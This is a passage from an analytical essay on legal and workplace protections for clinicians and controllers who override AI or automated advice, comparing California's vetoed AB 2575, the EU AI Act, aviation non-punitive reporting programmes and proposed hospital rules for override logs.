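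The bill could protect some careless people. It has no exception for recklessness, and protection depends on what the professional judged appropriate, not on whether that judgment was reasonable. A nurse who closes an alert without reading it has arguably made no judgment, so she would not be protected. A confident nurse who understands sepsis poorly might be protected from discipline, although the hospital could still try to act on other evidence that she was practising badly.

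### How California narrowed its bill

California came closer to passing such a law. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 with the backing of the California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes an early version that would have banned retaliation against workers for overriding technology or complying with it, and required hospitals to give staff detailed information about each AI tool. It would also have banned technology that would replace a worker's professional judgment. Technology groups objected that this last ban could cover radiology software that finds tumours.

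Ortega agreed in April to drop that ban and to limit the protection to retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance. Even so, the bill got only 18 of the 21 votes it needed in the 40-member state Senate on August 28, with 10 against and 12 not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. The Senate agreed to reconsider, amended the bill the same day and passed it on August 31.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, no longer included the duty to inform staff about each tool. It compares with the federal bill as follows:

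| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an override | Banned if the professional judged it appropriate for the patient | Banned if the override is the only reason |
| Punishing someone for following the advice | Not covered | Banned if following it is the only reason |
| Access to the override log | No sharing of data on identifiable professionals | Not covered |
| Malpractice claims against the clinician | Still allowed | Still allowed |
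| Who would enforce the ban on punishment | Labor Department, state authorities, and workers in federal court | California's Labor Commissioner |

AB 2575 treated overriding and following AI recommendations alike, so it would not have influenced the nurse's choice in the way the federal bill might. Ortega's reason, given in a statement to the committee, was that workers face pressure to defer to AI and also risk blame when they follow recommendations that turn out to be wrong.

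But the word "solely" made the protection weak. An employer with any other genuine reason to dismiss someone could rely on that reason, even if the override started the case. The protection would probably not have helped Lynch.

The final text better addressed when advice becomes an order. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies. But those duties would not have included following a policy that required them to accept an AI output or forbade them to override it. A hospital could not have disciplined a nurse for breaking a policy that required nurses to follow sepsis alerts.

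### Who answers when nobody overrides

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits, though not to protect clinicians who override. Suppose a hospital's software recommends too much fluid, a nurse gives it, and the patient is harmed and sues the developer. The developer might argue that the nurse should have overridden the recommendation, and that her failure to do so was a *superseding cause*, an intervening act that breaks the causal link between the software and the injury and ends the developer's liability.

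The bill would have prohibited that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. A defendant could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, which might have reduced what it had to pay. The prohibition would have partly addressed the worry that clinicians become a "liability sink" for other people's decisions about the software, but it would not have protected the nurse if she were sued for malpractice.

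The two parts of the bill were connected. A developer that can escape liability because a nurse didn't override the system has a reason to include an override button, even if nurses are punished for pressing it.

### The arguments and the veto

Supporters said nurses are patients' last line of defence and must be able to challenge unsafe software. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the union's California affiliate, accused corporations of wanting machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet about it.

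Hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed the bill, as did the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. In an August 18 letter, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), the opposing coalition said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. It also said a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline.

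The letter's concern about the risk to patients if employers can't act on bad overrides is fair, but its description does not fit the bill's final text. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine her patient. The association's *Bill Tracker* says that the bill would have prohibited adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", but this is true only if the override was the sole reason for the action. A bad outcome alone would not have been enough for discipline, as a just culture also requires.

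Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the ban on the superseding-cause defence in the message.

The legislature had apparently anticipated this objection. Under the final text, the Commissioner had only to determine why the employer had acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care, and her finding would not settle a malpractice or licensing case.

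This probably would not have solved the problem entirely. If a hospital said it had fired a nurse for poor care and the nurse said it was for the override, the Commissioner would have had to judge whether the hospital's reason was genuine, which is hard without some view of how good the care was. But an agency could ask clinical experts for advice, and courts regularly decide employment cases that involve technical work. The objection is a better argument for adding clinical reviewers than for having no protection.

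The veto left existing law in place, and California already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. National Nurses United therefore overstated the veto's effect when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. Under existing law, a nurse who reports that a sepsis alert is unreliable has some protection, but it is less clear that she is protected if she overrides the alert without reporting it.

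### The laws that California did pass

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union had also sponsored. It requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date. The hospitals became neutral on the bill after amendments.

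AB 1979 addresses whether clinicians may use their judgment, while AB 2575 addressed what could happen to them afterwards. A nurse disciplined for an override could argue that her hospital had failed to take reasonable steps, since a right to use her judgment means little if she can lose her job for using it. No court can have tested that argument yet. The hospital could answer that its written policy allowing overrides was a reasonable step.

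Another new California law, SB 947, prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says that an employer that relies primarily on an automated system for these decisions must have a person corroborate the result. The employer must also tell the worker and, if asked, describe the data about her that it used.

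Under the law, a hospital in California could not let software suspend every nurse whose override rate passed a limit. But the law would not stop a manager from suspending a nurse after reading the same rates and checking a few charts, though it might help her find out that the override log had played a part. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and Lorena Gonzalez, the Labor Federation's president, told Johnson that there was still work to do on AI in health care (*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

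### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Software that recommends treatment will usually be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

Developers must build these systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. They must also design them so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and stays aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

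These duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The later date is the relevant one for most clinical software.

The AI Act gives people the ability to override an AI system but does not prohibit punishing them for doing so. It also does not specify who inside the organisation may search the logs or whether a manager may use them in a disciplinary case. The EU's flight data rule, by contrast, requires flight data programmes to be non-punitive.

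For most systems, the Act does not specifically require the log to show what the person decided or who that person was. But for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by the police, the log must identify the people who verified the match, and normally at least two people must verify it before anyone acts on it. These rules are meant to protect the person the system picked out, which is a good reason to keep names. However, an officer who rejects a match will know that the record can be traced to her, and the Act doesn't specify what her superiors may do with it.

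An employee could argue that someone who faces punishment for overriding lacks the "authority" and "support" that the Act requires. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so a hospital that used AI to rank nurses by their overrides would have further duties that could help the nurses. Those duties would not apply to a manager who sorted the log in an ordinary spreadsheet.

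Other European laws fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an employer to collect personal data only for stated purposes and forbids using the data later for an incompatible one. A hospital that told nurses its override log was only for improving the software would find it hard to justify using the log for discipline. But a hospital could name discipline as a purpose from the start, and would then have to show that this was lawful and proportionate.

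National employment law can give staff stronger protection. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the body that staff elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A works council could refuse an override log until the hospital agreed on who may see the names and when the hospital may use an entry for discipline, much as pilots' unions did with flight data. That agreement would still bind only the employer, and a prosecutor or a patient's lawyer could ask a court for the log.

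## What happened where punishment was removed

US air traffic control is a good place to check whether rules that protect people's records change their behaviour as intended. In 2009 the FAA took names off its error reports while introducing a programme that promised not to punish most errors that controllers reported. Software also detected controllers' errors automatically, so a controller, like a nurse with an override log, could not keep an event off the record by staying silent. However, the software detected mistakes rather than disagreements with its advice.

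### Automatic detection of controllers' errors

Controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. At the regional centres that handle cruising aircraft, this is normally 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The FAA called it an *operational error* if a controller let two aircraft get closer than that.

The centres had software that raised an alert when radar showed such a loss of separation. Controllers called it the "snitch patch". AVweb's *The Separation Game*, a column for pilots, says that the area manager's computer immediately printed a short report, and that the manager went to the controller if the cause was not obvious. Facilities that handled aircraft near airports had no such software in 2000, so the FAA relied on controllers there to report their own errors.

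The FAA's *Air Traffic Quality Assurance* (2002) told staff to log every alert and check whether it was valid, since radar can confuse two aircraft or show one jumping to a false position. If an error seemed to have occurred, a supervisor relieved the controller as soon as staffing allowed. The stated purpose was to let the controller listen to the recordings and write a statement while their memory was fresh.

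The consequences for a controller depended on the error's severity score out of 100. If the error scored 39 or less, the controller returned to work once the preliminary investigation ended. After a higher score, the controller might have to pass a skill check before returning, and faced another within 30 days. The FAA could withdraw a controller's certification only if the controller's overall record justified it.

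A fairly harmless error could score more than 39. Suppose one aircraft follows another at the same altitude, 4.9 miles behind it and closing slowly, and the controller notices and corrects the spacing. The error scores 25 points for the lack of vertical separation, 5 for the horizontal distance, 10 for flying the same course, 4 for the closing speed and 4 because the controller was aware of the problem. The total of 48 makes it a moderate error, although the aircraft are in no danger of colliding.

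The FAA also barred managers from arbitrarily using radar playback to start an error report. If managers came across an error while reviewing a controller's performance, they had to attribute it to the facility. They could give the controller extra training but could not withdraw certification.

### Did controllers change how they worked?

The controllers' union thought the old system made its members overcautious, according to *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective* (2000), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The union said that controllers had to retrain after an error, which could keep them from their duties for two days to three weeks. To avoid this, they might keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5. FAA managers replied that retraining was not a punishment and that they docked pay only in extreme cases.

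On a full route, widening the spacing from 5 to 7 miles would cut the number of aircraft by 29 percent. But the union was in a dispute with the FAA at the time, and the auditors did not measure the spacing.

AVweb's column also attributes the extra spacing to the snitch patch. It tells pilots to expect spacing of 7 or 8 miles under a centre's control, where the minimum is 5, and about 5 miles near airports, where the minimum is usually 3 and there was no snitch patch. If these figures are right, controllers added about 2 miles even without the patch, so it can explain at most about one more mile at centres.

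The FAA seems to have believed that fear of an error report affected spacing. AVweb's *New FAA Midair Incident Reporting Standards Implemented*, citing USA Today, describes a later rule that gave controllers a 10 percent margin, so that 4.5 miles was acceptable where 5 were required. The head of the FAA's air traffic safety oversight service said the margin would encourage controllers to space traffic more closely at busy airports without risking a citation. Radar recordings could have shown whether spacing changed, but none of these sources compares spacing before and after a rule change.

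If controllers did add a margin, it mostly cost time and fuel, whereas a nurse who follows a wrong alert can harm a patient.

### The changes of 2009

In July 2009 the FAA announced that error reports would no longer include the controller's name. According to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting*, the controller's facility would still know the controller's identity so it could arrange training. Controllers would stay in position after an error unless they needed to be removed. They also had until the end of the next business day to report an incident, instead of four hours.

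When the FAA took names off its error reports, it was already introducing the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), a voluntary reporting programme modelled on one for airline staff. ATSAP started in July 2008 and covered a third of the country by the time the names were removed, according to State Aviation Journal's *New FAA Safety Culture Reflected in Operational Error Reporting*. It reached every facility by October 2010.

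The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2009) sets out the procedure. A controller files a report online, normally within 24 hours of the end of the working day. A committee then decides whether to accept it, with one member each from the union, air traffic management and the FAA office that regulates air traffic control. If the committee accepts the report, managers may not discipline the controller or withdraw certification over the event, but the committee can require training. If nobody else knows about the event and the three members cannot agree, they delete the information.

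ATSAP excludes gross negligence, crime, substance abuse, falsified reports and breaches of procedure that were "not inadvertent". Read literally, the last exclusion applies to a controller who knowingly departed from a procedure because following it seemed dangerous, which is the case most like a nurse overriding an alert.

### Why reported errors rose by half

Fiscal 2010, which began in October 2009, was the first full year after names were removed from the reports. Reported operational errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA said this was mostly because controllers were reporting more, through programmes such as ATSAP, and because new software was detecting errors near airports.

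The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disputes that better reporting explains the rise in errors. The regional centres had used automatic detection for years, so better reporting should have made less difference there, yet their errors rose by 39 percent. The auditors also found that 147 of the additional errors came from a change in what counted as an error. Southern California had a waiver that let aircraft land side by side with less than the normal spacing. The FAA's own safety regulator revoked the waiver as unsafe, and landings that had been legal were then counted as errors.

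The comparison becomes more striking without those landings:

| Facilities | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |
| Regional centres | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All others | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All others, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

If the new reporting rules had been the main cause, the facilities that relied on self-reporting should have seen a much larger increase than the centres. The difference was only 3 percentage points.

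Controllers did not necessarily make 40 percent more mistakes. The FAA had also begun to insist that controllers catch pilots who repeated an instruction incorrectly, and better replay tools made it easier to confirm an error. Both changes could have raised the count at every kind of facility. But the more serious errors, which are harder to miss, also increased. The rate of errors in which aircraft lost more than a quarter of the required separation rose by 36 percent, although that figure may include some of the reclassified landings. The number of the most severe errors rose from 37 to 43, which could easily be chance, and then to 55 the next year.

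The FAA's explanation has another problem. About half of ATSAP's event reports concerned events missing from the FAA's official error database, and the auditors warned that any errors among them might not be in the official count. If so, those reports cannot have raised the count. The count also rose only from 1,887 to 1,895 in fiscal 2011, when ATSAP covered the whole country for the first time, though it would have been about 2,050 if the FAA had not decided that 157 events at Charlotte airport were harmless.

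The FAA also dropped its yearly limits on errors at each facility when it introduced ATSAP. Until then, exceeding the limit could hurt a manager's evaluation and pay, according to NATCA's *ATSAP*, a page by the controllers' union. Earlier investigations had found that managers at Dallas/Fort Worth deliberately misclassified errors to keep the count down. Some of the increase may therefore have come from managers who no longer had a reason to hide errors, rather than from controllers who were less afraid.

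Punishment did not keep controllers' errors down under the old system. They rose by 51 percent between fiscal 1996 and fiscal 2000, much faster than traffic. The rise in 2010 is therefore weak evidence that removing punishment did harm by making controllers less afraid of the consequences, and equally weak evidence that it made flying safer.

### What the auditors criticised in ATSAP

Controllers and other staff had filed more than 41,000 ATSAP reports by the end of 2011, and the FAA used them to fix problems. For example, reports showed that a Chicago facility had trouble telling pilots that construction had shortened a runway, and the FAA changed the procedure nationally.

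Most of the criticisms in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) concern the drawbacks of confidentiality. If a controller's managers didn't know about an event, the committee didn't check the report with the facility, because asking questions would have revealed that someone had filed it. About half of the event reports therefore went unverified. A manager who asked for data on his own facility's errors got it without the times or the controllers' positions, and could do little with it.

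The committees also rarely required training, doing so for 108 of about 8,500 event reports (1.3 percent) in fiscal 2011. In one case, a trainee certified on a first position eight days earlier let a small aircraft and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close. The manager asked for training, but the committee refused because the trainee had no history of poor performance. Committee members worried that training would alert managers to a confidential report, and many controllers saw training as punishment.

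This frustrated managers. *Embracing Skill Enhancement* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that their association's president told Congress that some of them found their "hands tied". An FAA safety official replied that the committees had supported managers who studied the event and explained which skills the controller lacked. Some managers wrongly thought they could not even discuss an event with a controller who had filed a report.

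By December 2011 the committees had rejected only 8 of more than 28,000 event reports under the clause that contains the exclusion for gross negligence. They had accepted reports about controllers who fell asleep or watched a video player on duty, and this protected them from discipline. Committee members told the auditors they struggled to agree on what gross negligence meant.

Some committees also ignored the 24-hour deadline because management had told them to do so to win controllers' trust. The auditors pointed out that a controller could then wait to see whether anyone had noticed an error and report it only if someone had. Protection that depends on filing a report can reward people for waiting. An override log would avoid this if the protection applied to the log entry itself.

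### Denmark and the US railways

Under Denmark's 2001 reporting law, air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law required reports, protected the people who filed them from punishment, and made it an offence for officials to reveal who had reported. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to drink or drugs.

Controllers cannot have made sixty times as many mistakes in a year, so almost all of the increase must have come from more reporting. But the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality all began together, and there was no comparison group, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

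In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which the Federal Railroad Administration began testing at four US railways in the 2000s, workers report near misses to an outside agency, now NASA, which removes their names. A team from the union, the railway and the regulator then looks for causes and recommends changes. An early evaluation for the regulator found that one test site moved 31 percent more railway cars between incidents than before, or about 24 percent fewer incidents per car. The evaluation also reported fewer disciplinary cases and better relations between workers and managers.

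This is better evidence of safety than a count of reports, but it comes from one site, and a site that had just had an unusually bad period would probably have improved anyway. The reviewers' recommendations may also have prevented incidents by fixing equipment or procedures. That would be a benefit of the programme, but it would not mean that workers used their judgment more freely.

C3RS also does not protect a worker whose mistake someone observed and reported to management as it happened. A hospital that copied this condition might protect nobody, because the software records every override as it happens.

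### Hospitals

US hospitals have widely adopted just culture, with little visible effect on how staff think their employers treat mistakes. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) reported that 211 of 270 surveyed hospitals had adopted it, and that more than half of those thought it had helped.

Staff surveys were less encouraging. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects results from hospitals that use its safety culture questionnaire. Staff said whether their mistakes were held against them, whether a report seemed to be about the person instead of the problem, and whether they worried that mistakes went into their personnel files. On average, 43 percent of answers were favourable in 2007 and 47 percent in 2018, among the lowest scores in the survey in both years.

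A gain of 4 points in 11 years is close to a null result, but it is not a fair test of just culture because hospitals choose whether to submit their results and the group changes each year. Some hospitals may also have adopted the policy on paper while managers went on as before, and the hospital leaders, who answered Edwards's questions, would not necessarily know this.

AHRQ's scores for "response to error" have since risen to a little over 60 percent, mostly because the agency changed the questionnaire. It dropped the question about personnel files and added questions about whether the unit focuses on learning and supports staff who make errors. A hospital that compared its old and new scores could easily conclude that its staff had become less afraid.

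Neither AHRQ's scores nor the more favourable results from Mersey Care show whether clinicians made better decisions. A nurse could believe that her hospital treats mistakes fairly and still follow a wrong alert because a written protocol requires it.

### European aircrew who still hold back

European airlines have had non-punitive rules for years, but some of their staff are still reluctant to report. EASA (2026) studied how employment and working conditions affect aviation safety, using surveys of aviation professionals and safety reports from Europe's central database. It found no systemic causal link between these conditions and worse safety outcomes, but said that reporting culture needed strengthening.

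The reluctance seems to be greatest among people with insecure jobs. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns*, the study raised concerns that staff in more flexible forms of employment may be less willing to report fatigue, including crew who work through brokers or for companies that lease out aircraft with their staff. Respondents mentioned their careers, uncertainty about their contracts and how the company might react.

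Traditional network airlines had more fatigue reports in the database than low-cost airlines did. That could mean their crews were more tired or more willing to report it, and the survey answers suggest the second. This also makes the finding of no link to safety outcomes less reassuring, because the database omits whatever people did not report. EASA's *Article 89 Report* acknowledges limits in the available data, and ETF, the European transport workers' federation, argues that surveys reveal concerns that occurrence reports miss.

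A separate survey of nearly 7,000 pilots and cabin crew at more than 100 airlines found more widespread fear. ETSC's *EU study highlights aviation safety concerns linked to regulatory and social gaps* reports that 35 to 45 percent avoided reporting fatigue or health problems because they feared for their careers, and that more than 10 percent did not report safety incidents at all. The Irish Examiner's *Europe's air safety at risk amid cost-cutting and staff pressures, study warns* appears to cover the same survey, and reports that nearly one in three pilots and almost half of cabin crew sometimes hesitated to declare themselves unfit to fly.

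People with grievances may have been more willing to answer, so these percentages could be too high for aircrew as a whole. But they fit the complaint from pilots' unions that employers can retaliate without formal discipline. For example, an airline may never have to explain why it stopped offering work to a pilot on a short contract.

### Reports, attitudes, outcomes and judgment

The evidence covers quite different things:

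| Where | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control | Errors on record | Up 53% in a year | Definitions, detection and managers' incentives changed too |
| Denmark | Reports filed | From about 15 to more than 900 a year | A duty to report began at the same time |
| US railways | Safety outcomes | 31% more cars moved between incidents | One site |
| US hospitals | Attitudes | From 43% to 47% favourable in 11 years | The hospitals changed from year to year |
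| European aircrew | Attitudes and what people say they do | 35–45% avoid reporting fatigue or illness | No comparison with a time or place without protection |

There is fairly strong evidence, mainly from Denmark, that removing punishment leads to more reports. The evidence that it changes attitudes is weak, and the evidence that it prevents accidents is promising but limited.

None of these studies measured independence of judgment, meaning whether people became more willing to act against advice or instructions they had good reason to think were wrong. In the ETSC figures, more than 40 percent of crew said their contract influenced their ability to make critical safety decisions, but this is self-reported and concerns job security rather than a record of what they did. The union's claim about 7-mile spacing does concern a record, but nobody tested it.

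Pilots' responses to resolution advisories don't clearly fill this gap, although they are recorded decisions about a machine's instructions and European airlines have to monitor flight data without punishing crews. Under the fairer scoring method, pilots followed only about 55 percent of the advisories. A critic of non-punitive monitoring could say it makes pilots careless, while a supporter could say pilots feel free to use their own judgment.

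The figure supports neither view. The radar study did not compare pilots before and after their airlines adopted non-punitive rules, or pilots at airlines that kept to the rules with those at airlines that broke them. Many of the failures were slow or weak responses rather than refusals. Fear of the record could also make pilots either more or less likely to comply.

Business-jet crews followed fewer resolution advisories than airline crews, and many business jets are too light for the international flight data requirement to apply. Monitoring may explain the difference, but business-jet crews also differ in their training and in the kind of flying they do. Because following a resolution advisory is nearly always right, even a clear rise in compliance would show that pilots had become better at following a reliable system, but not what they would do when it was wrong.

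## Review rules for an AI override log

An airline's flight data agreement is a good starting point for an override log, but a hospital could not copy it unchanged. Clinical software gives far more advice than a collision avoidance system, and much of that advice is wrong. The hospital also has to keep staff names in patients' records, and it may save money when staff follow the software's recommendations.

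### What would have to change

The most practical problem is volume. In the 2023 records with a 98 percent override rate, clinicians overrode roughly 2,300 alerts a day. Spending 15 minutes on each override would take gatekeepers more than 200,000 hours a year, the work of over 120 full-time employees. Airlines can try to assess every resolution advisory, but a hospital has to review a random sample and contact staff only when the patient's chart leaves an important question open. Random selection also ensures that nobody comes under review just for disagreeing often.

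An airline sets its own limits, so it has good reason to ask why a crew exceeded one. A hospital can't treat an override the same way, because the alert itself may be inappropriate. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers considered only 7 percent of the alerts appropriate. Reviewers therefore have to judge the recommendation before anyone asks about the person's conduct.

An override log has no entry when the software gives no advice, so nurses get no credit in it for catching cases the software missed. Melissa Beebe, a UC Davis nurse, told National Nurses United (2024) that she had sent patients to intensive care for whom the sepsis alert never went off. The union's magazine also cites research in which one widely used warning system missed more than 67 percent of sepsis cases. Reviewers therefore also need a sample of patients who got no alert.

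Some disagreements can be avoided. Lawton and colleagues tested six ways for AI to support a consultation and argue that it need not recommend a treatment by default. If a tool only shows that a patient's kidney function is getting worse, the clinician has no recommendation to override.

Names are harder to remove in hospitals than in aviation. An airline can delete the link between a flight and its crew within days, but a nurse starting her shift may need to know who stopped a drug and why. So the hospital has to leave the name in the patient's record, give reviewers a copy without it, and stop managers from searching the original by employee.

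The software's vendor may hold a third copy, which it could use to retrain its model, sell managers a dashboard that ranks clinicians, or defend itself in court. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told Healthcare Innovation that vendors of electronic health records typically have hold-harmless clauses, which leave the liability with the health system, and that he sees something similar happening with AI. An agreement between a hospital and its staff does not bind the vendor, so the purchase contract has to include the same limits.

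The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) suggest suitable terms for sharing data with vendors in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They advise hospitals to define how a vendor may use exported data, send only the minimum necessary, ban re-identification, and reserve the right to audit the vendor and penalise breaches. They wrote these terms mainly to protect patients, but a hospital could apply them almost unchanged to data about its staff.

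Cost creates a conflict of interest that is weaker in flight safety, where airlines and pilots both want to avoid a crash. naviHealth's 1 percent target shows how an employer can gain when staff follow an algorithm. Staffing software can have the same effect. National Nurses United reports that nurses at one hospital said they were losing the help of resource nurses, who assist with emergencies, because the software calculated that demand did not justify them. A ban on discipline is not enough, because an employer can also put pressure on staff through targets and budgets. The rules therefore have to forbid override targets and keep budget managers out of the review.

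Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight, in which people use data from many cases to retrain or redesign a system, from compliance oversight, in which they enforce regulations and contracts. If the same manager uses the same log for both, staff have little reason to believe that the log is only for learning.

A gatekeeper's independence often comes from the pilots' union. Many people who work with AI have no union, or one too weak to negotiate for an independent gatekeeper. They could elect a gatekeeper by secret ballot, but a nurse elected to the role would still work for the hospital and might fear for her job. An outside body could hold the names instead, as NASA does for the US railways' reporting system. Somebody outside the hospital should also check that managers follow the rules. The Joint Commission plans a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, which could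 include such a check.

### What hospitals and nurses have proposed

Hospitals have mostly extended their existing incident reporting systems. Duke Health has an AI flag in its safety reports and has opened an inbox where staff can report AI problems that did not threaten safety. MedStar wants to test its AI tools repeatedly, much as hospitals use the Leapfrog evaluation to test clinical decision support. Such tests could find errors without relying on staff to notice them and without recording what any clinician did.

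The Joint Commission guidance (CHAI, 2025) recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation. These events include near misses, unsafe recommendations and a sharp drop in performance after an update. The reports would let hospitals learn from each other without identifying patients or hospitals. Blinding protects a hospital from outsiders, but a nurse who overrides an alert mainly needs protection from her own hospital.

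In their guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI also tell hospitals to build a dashboard and monitor their AI tools, checking those that affect clinical decisions more often. Override rates would be an obvious measure to include on the dashboard. The two organizations recommend strict access controls and regular audits of access logs for sensitive data, but they don't say whether managers may see how often each clinician overrides a tool.

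National Nurses United comes closer to addressing the log, because it wants limits on the data employers collect about workers as well as a right to override without discipline. It wants workers to know what data employers collect, why, where it is stored, and whether employers share or sell it. The union also wants to bargain over technology before a hospital selects it, when the hospital can most easily change the vendor's contract.

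Its requirement that workers opt in to data collection is less practical. A hospital has to record who treated a patient, whether or not the nurse agrees. If nurses could keep their decisions out of the review copy, those who feared the log most would probably do so, and the hospital would lose the evidence it needed to detect that fear. A better compromise would be to include every decision in the review copy without names and make interviews voluntary.

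### Just culture for AI assistants in aviation

European aviation researchers have considered the fear of blame more directly. HAIKU, an EU-funded project, developed prototype AI assistants for pilots, controllers and airport staff. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. One prototype, for control towers, can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. A stored record of those vetoes would be an override log.

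Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, describes a double bind in which a pilot may be blamed for ignoring an AI's advice or for following it. Kirwan expects that people worried about blame may avoid using the AI or always agree with it when a situation is not clear-cut, and that they may also be less honest in reports. A pilot who admitted preferring his own experience even though the AI might have been right could regret the admission in court.

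Three experts considered how an AI assistant might change the answers to the 48 questions in EUROCONTROL's safety culture questionnaire. They expected a high impact on just culture and reporting, among other areas. Kirwan calls the results speculative because the sample was small and assistants this autonomous did not yet exist in aviation.

Kirwan wants managers to ensure that AI assistants do not act as "snitches", and to agree on just culture principles with unions. But he wants an assistant to be a "living black box" that could reconstruct an incident, including the thinking behind decisions. These aims conflict unless strict rules limit who can read the recording. He also suggests recording what people do when things go right, which would help reviewers see good overrides as well as bad ones.

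Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out 165 requirements for designing AI assistants. Kirwan warns that just culture could be a "major deal-breaker" for unions if their members risk prosecution with little legal precedent. He recommends testing hypothetical cases in "legal sandboxes" to see how courts might treat them. This would help before an accident, but the results would not bind a court.

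Legal and operational experts disagree about whether just culture needs to change. Franchina (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, says that it should take AI into account but not be amended. He asks whether a controller has a duty to follow AI suggestions and whether a court could use them as evidence. Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, think the concept may need redefining. They point out that the EU definition protects decisions in line with a person's training, and that controllers get no formal training in AI. An employer that hasn't taught its staff how a tool fails would therefore find it hard to blame them for misjudging it. This argument also works under the existing definition, so the disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems.

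EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, is still developing its rules on AI. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI for comment in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, with accountability among the main concerns. In a paper for ICAO, EASA says that a workable human role includes override and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Like the EU AI Act, the paper covers the ability to override but not punishment for using it.

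AI assistants may record much more than a decision. A HAIKU cockpit prototype measures a pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance to detect whether a sudden event has startled the pilot. African Pilot (2026) reports that pilots' organisations warn such monitoring could undermine trust unless it is voluntary and has strict safeguards. If an override log included these data, a lawyer could argue that a pilot rejected good advice because he was panicking.

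| Proposal | Incident reports | Override records |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Health | AI flag and issues inbox | No rule described |
| MedStar Health | AI option in safety reports | No rule described |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary, blinded reporting | General data security only |
| US nurses' union | Not the main concern | No discipline for appropriate overrides, and limits on data collection |
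| Kirwan's work for HAIKU | Just culture agreed with unions | AI must not inform on staff, but access rules are left open |

### A model rule

The rules below are for a hospital, though an insurer or air traffic control provider could adapt them. "Borrowed" means that flight data programmes or other systems already have a similar rule.

1. Permitted uses (borrowed, except for the ban on targets). The hospital may use the log to improve software, procedures and training. It may not use the log to decide anyone's discipline, pay, promotion or shifts, whether the person followed the advice or overrode it. It may not set override targets. The vendor must accept the same limits.
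2. Separation (new). The patient's record keeps staff names. A review copy stores the advice, the information on the screen, the response and any reason, with a code in place of each name. It contains no data about the clinician's body. Managers may not search patients' records by employee to recreate the log.
3. Access (mostly borrowed). Only a gatekeeper chosen by the staff can link a code to a name. The gatekeeper may not manage anyone whose decisions are in the log. Staff can see who has opened the entries about them, which is new.
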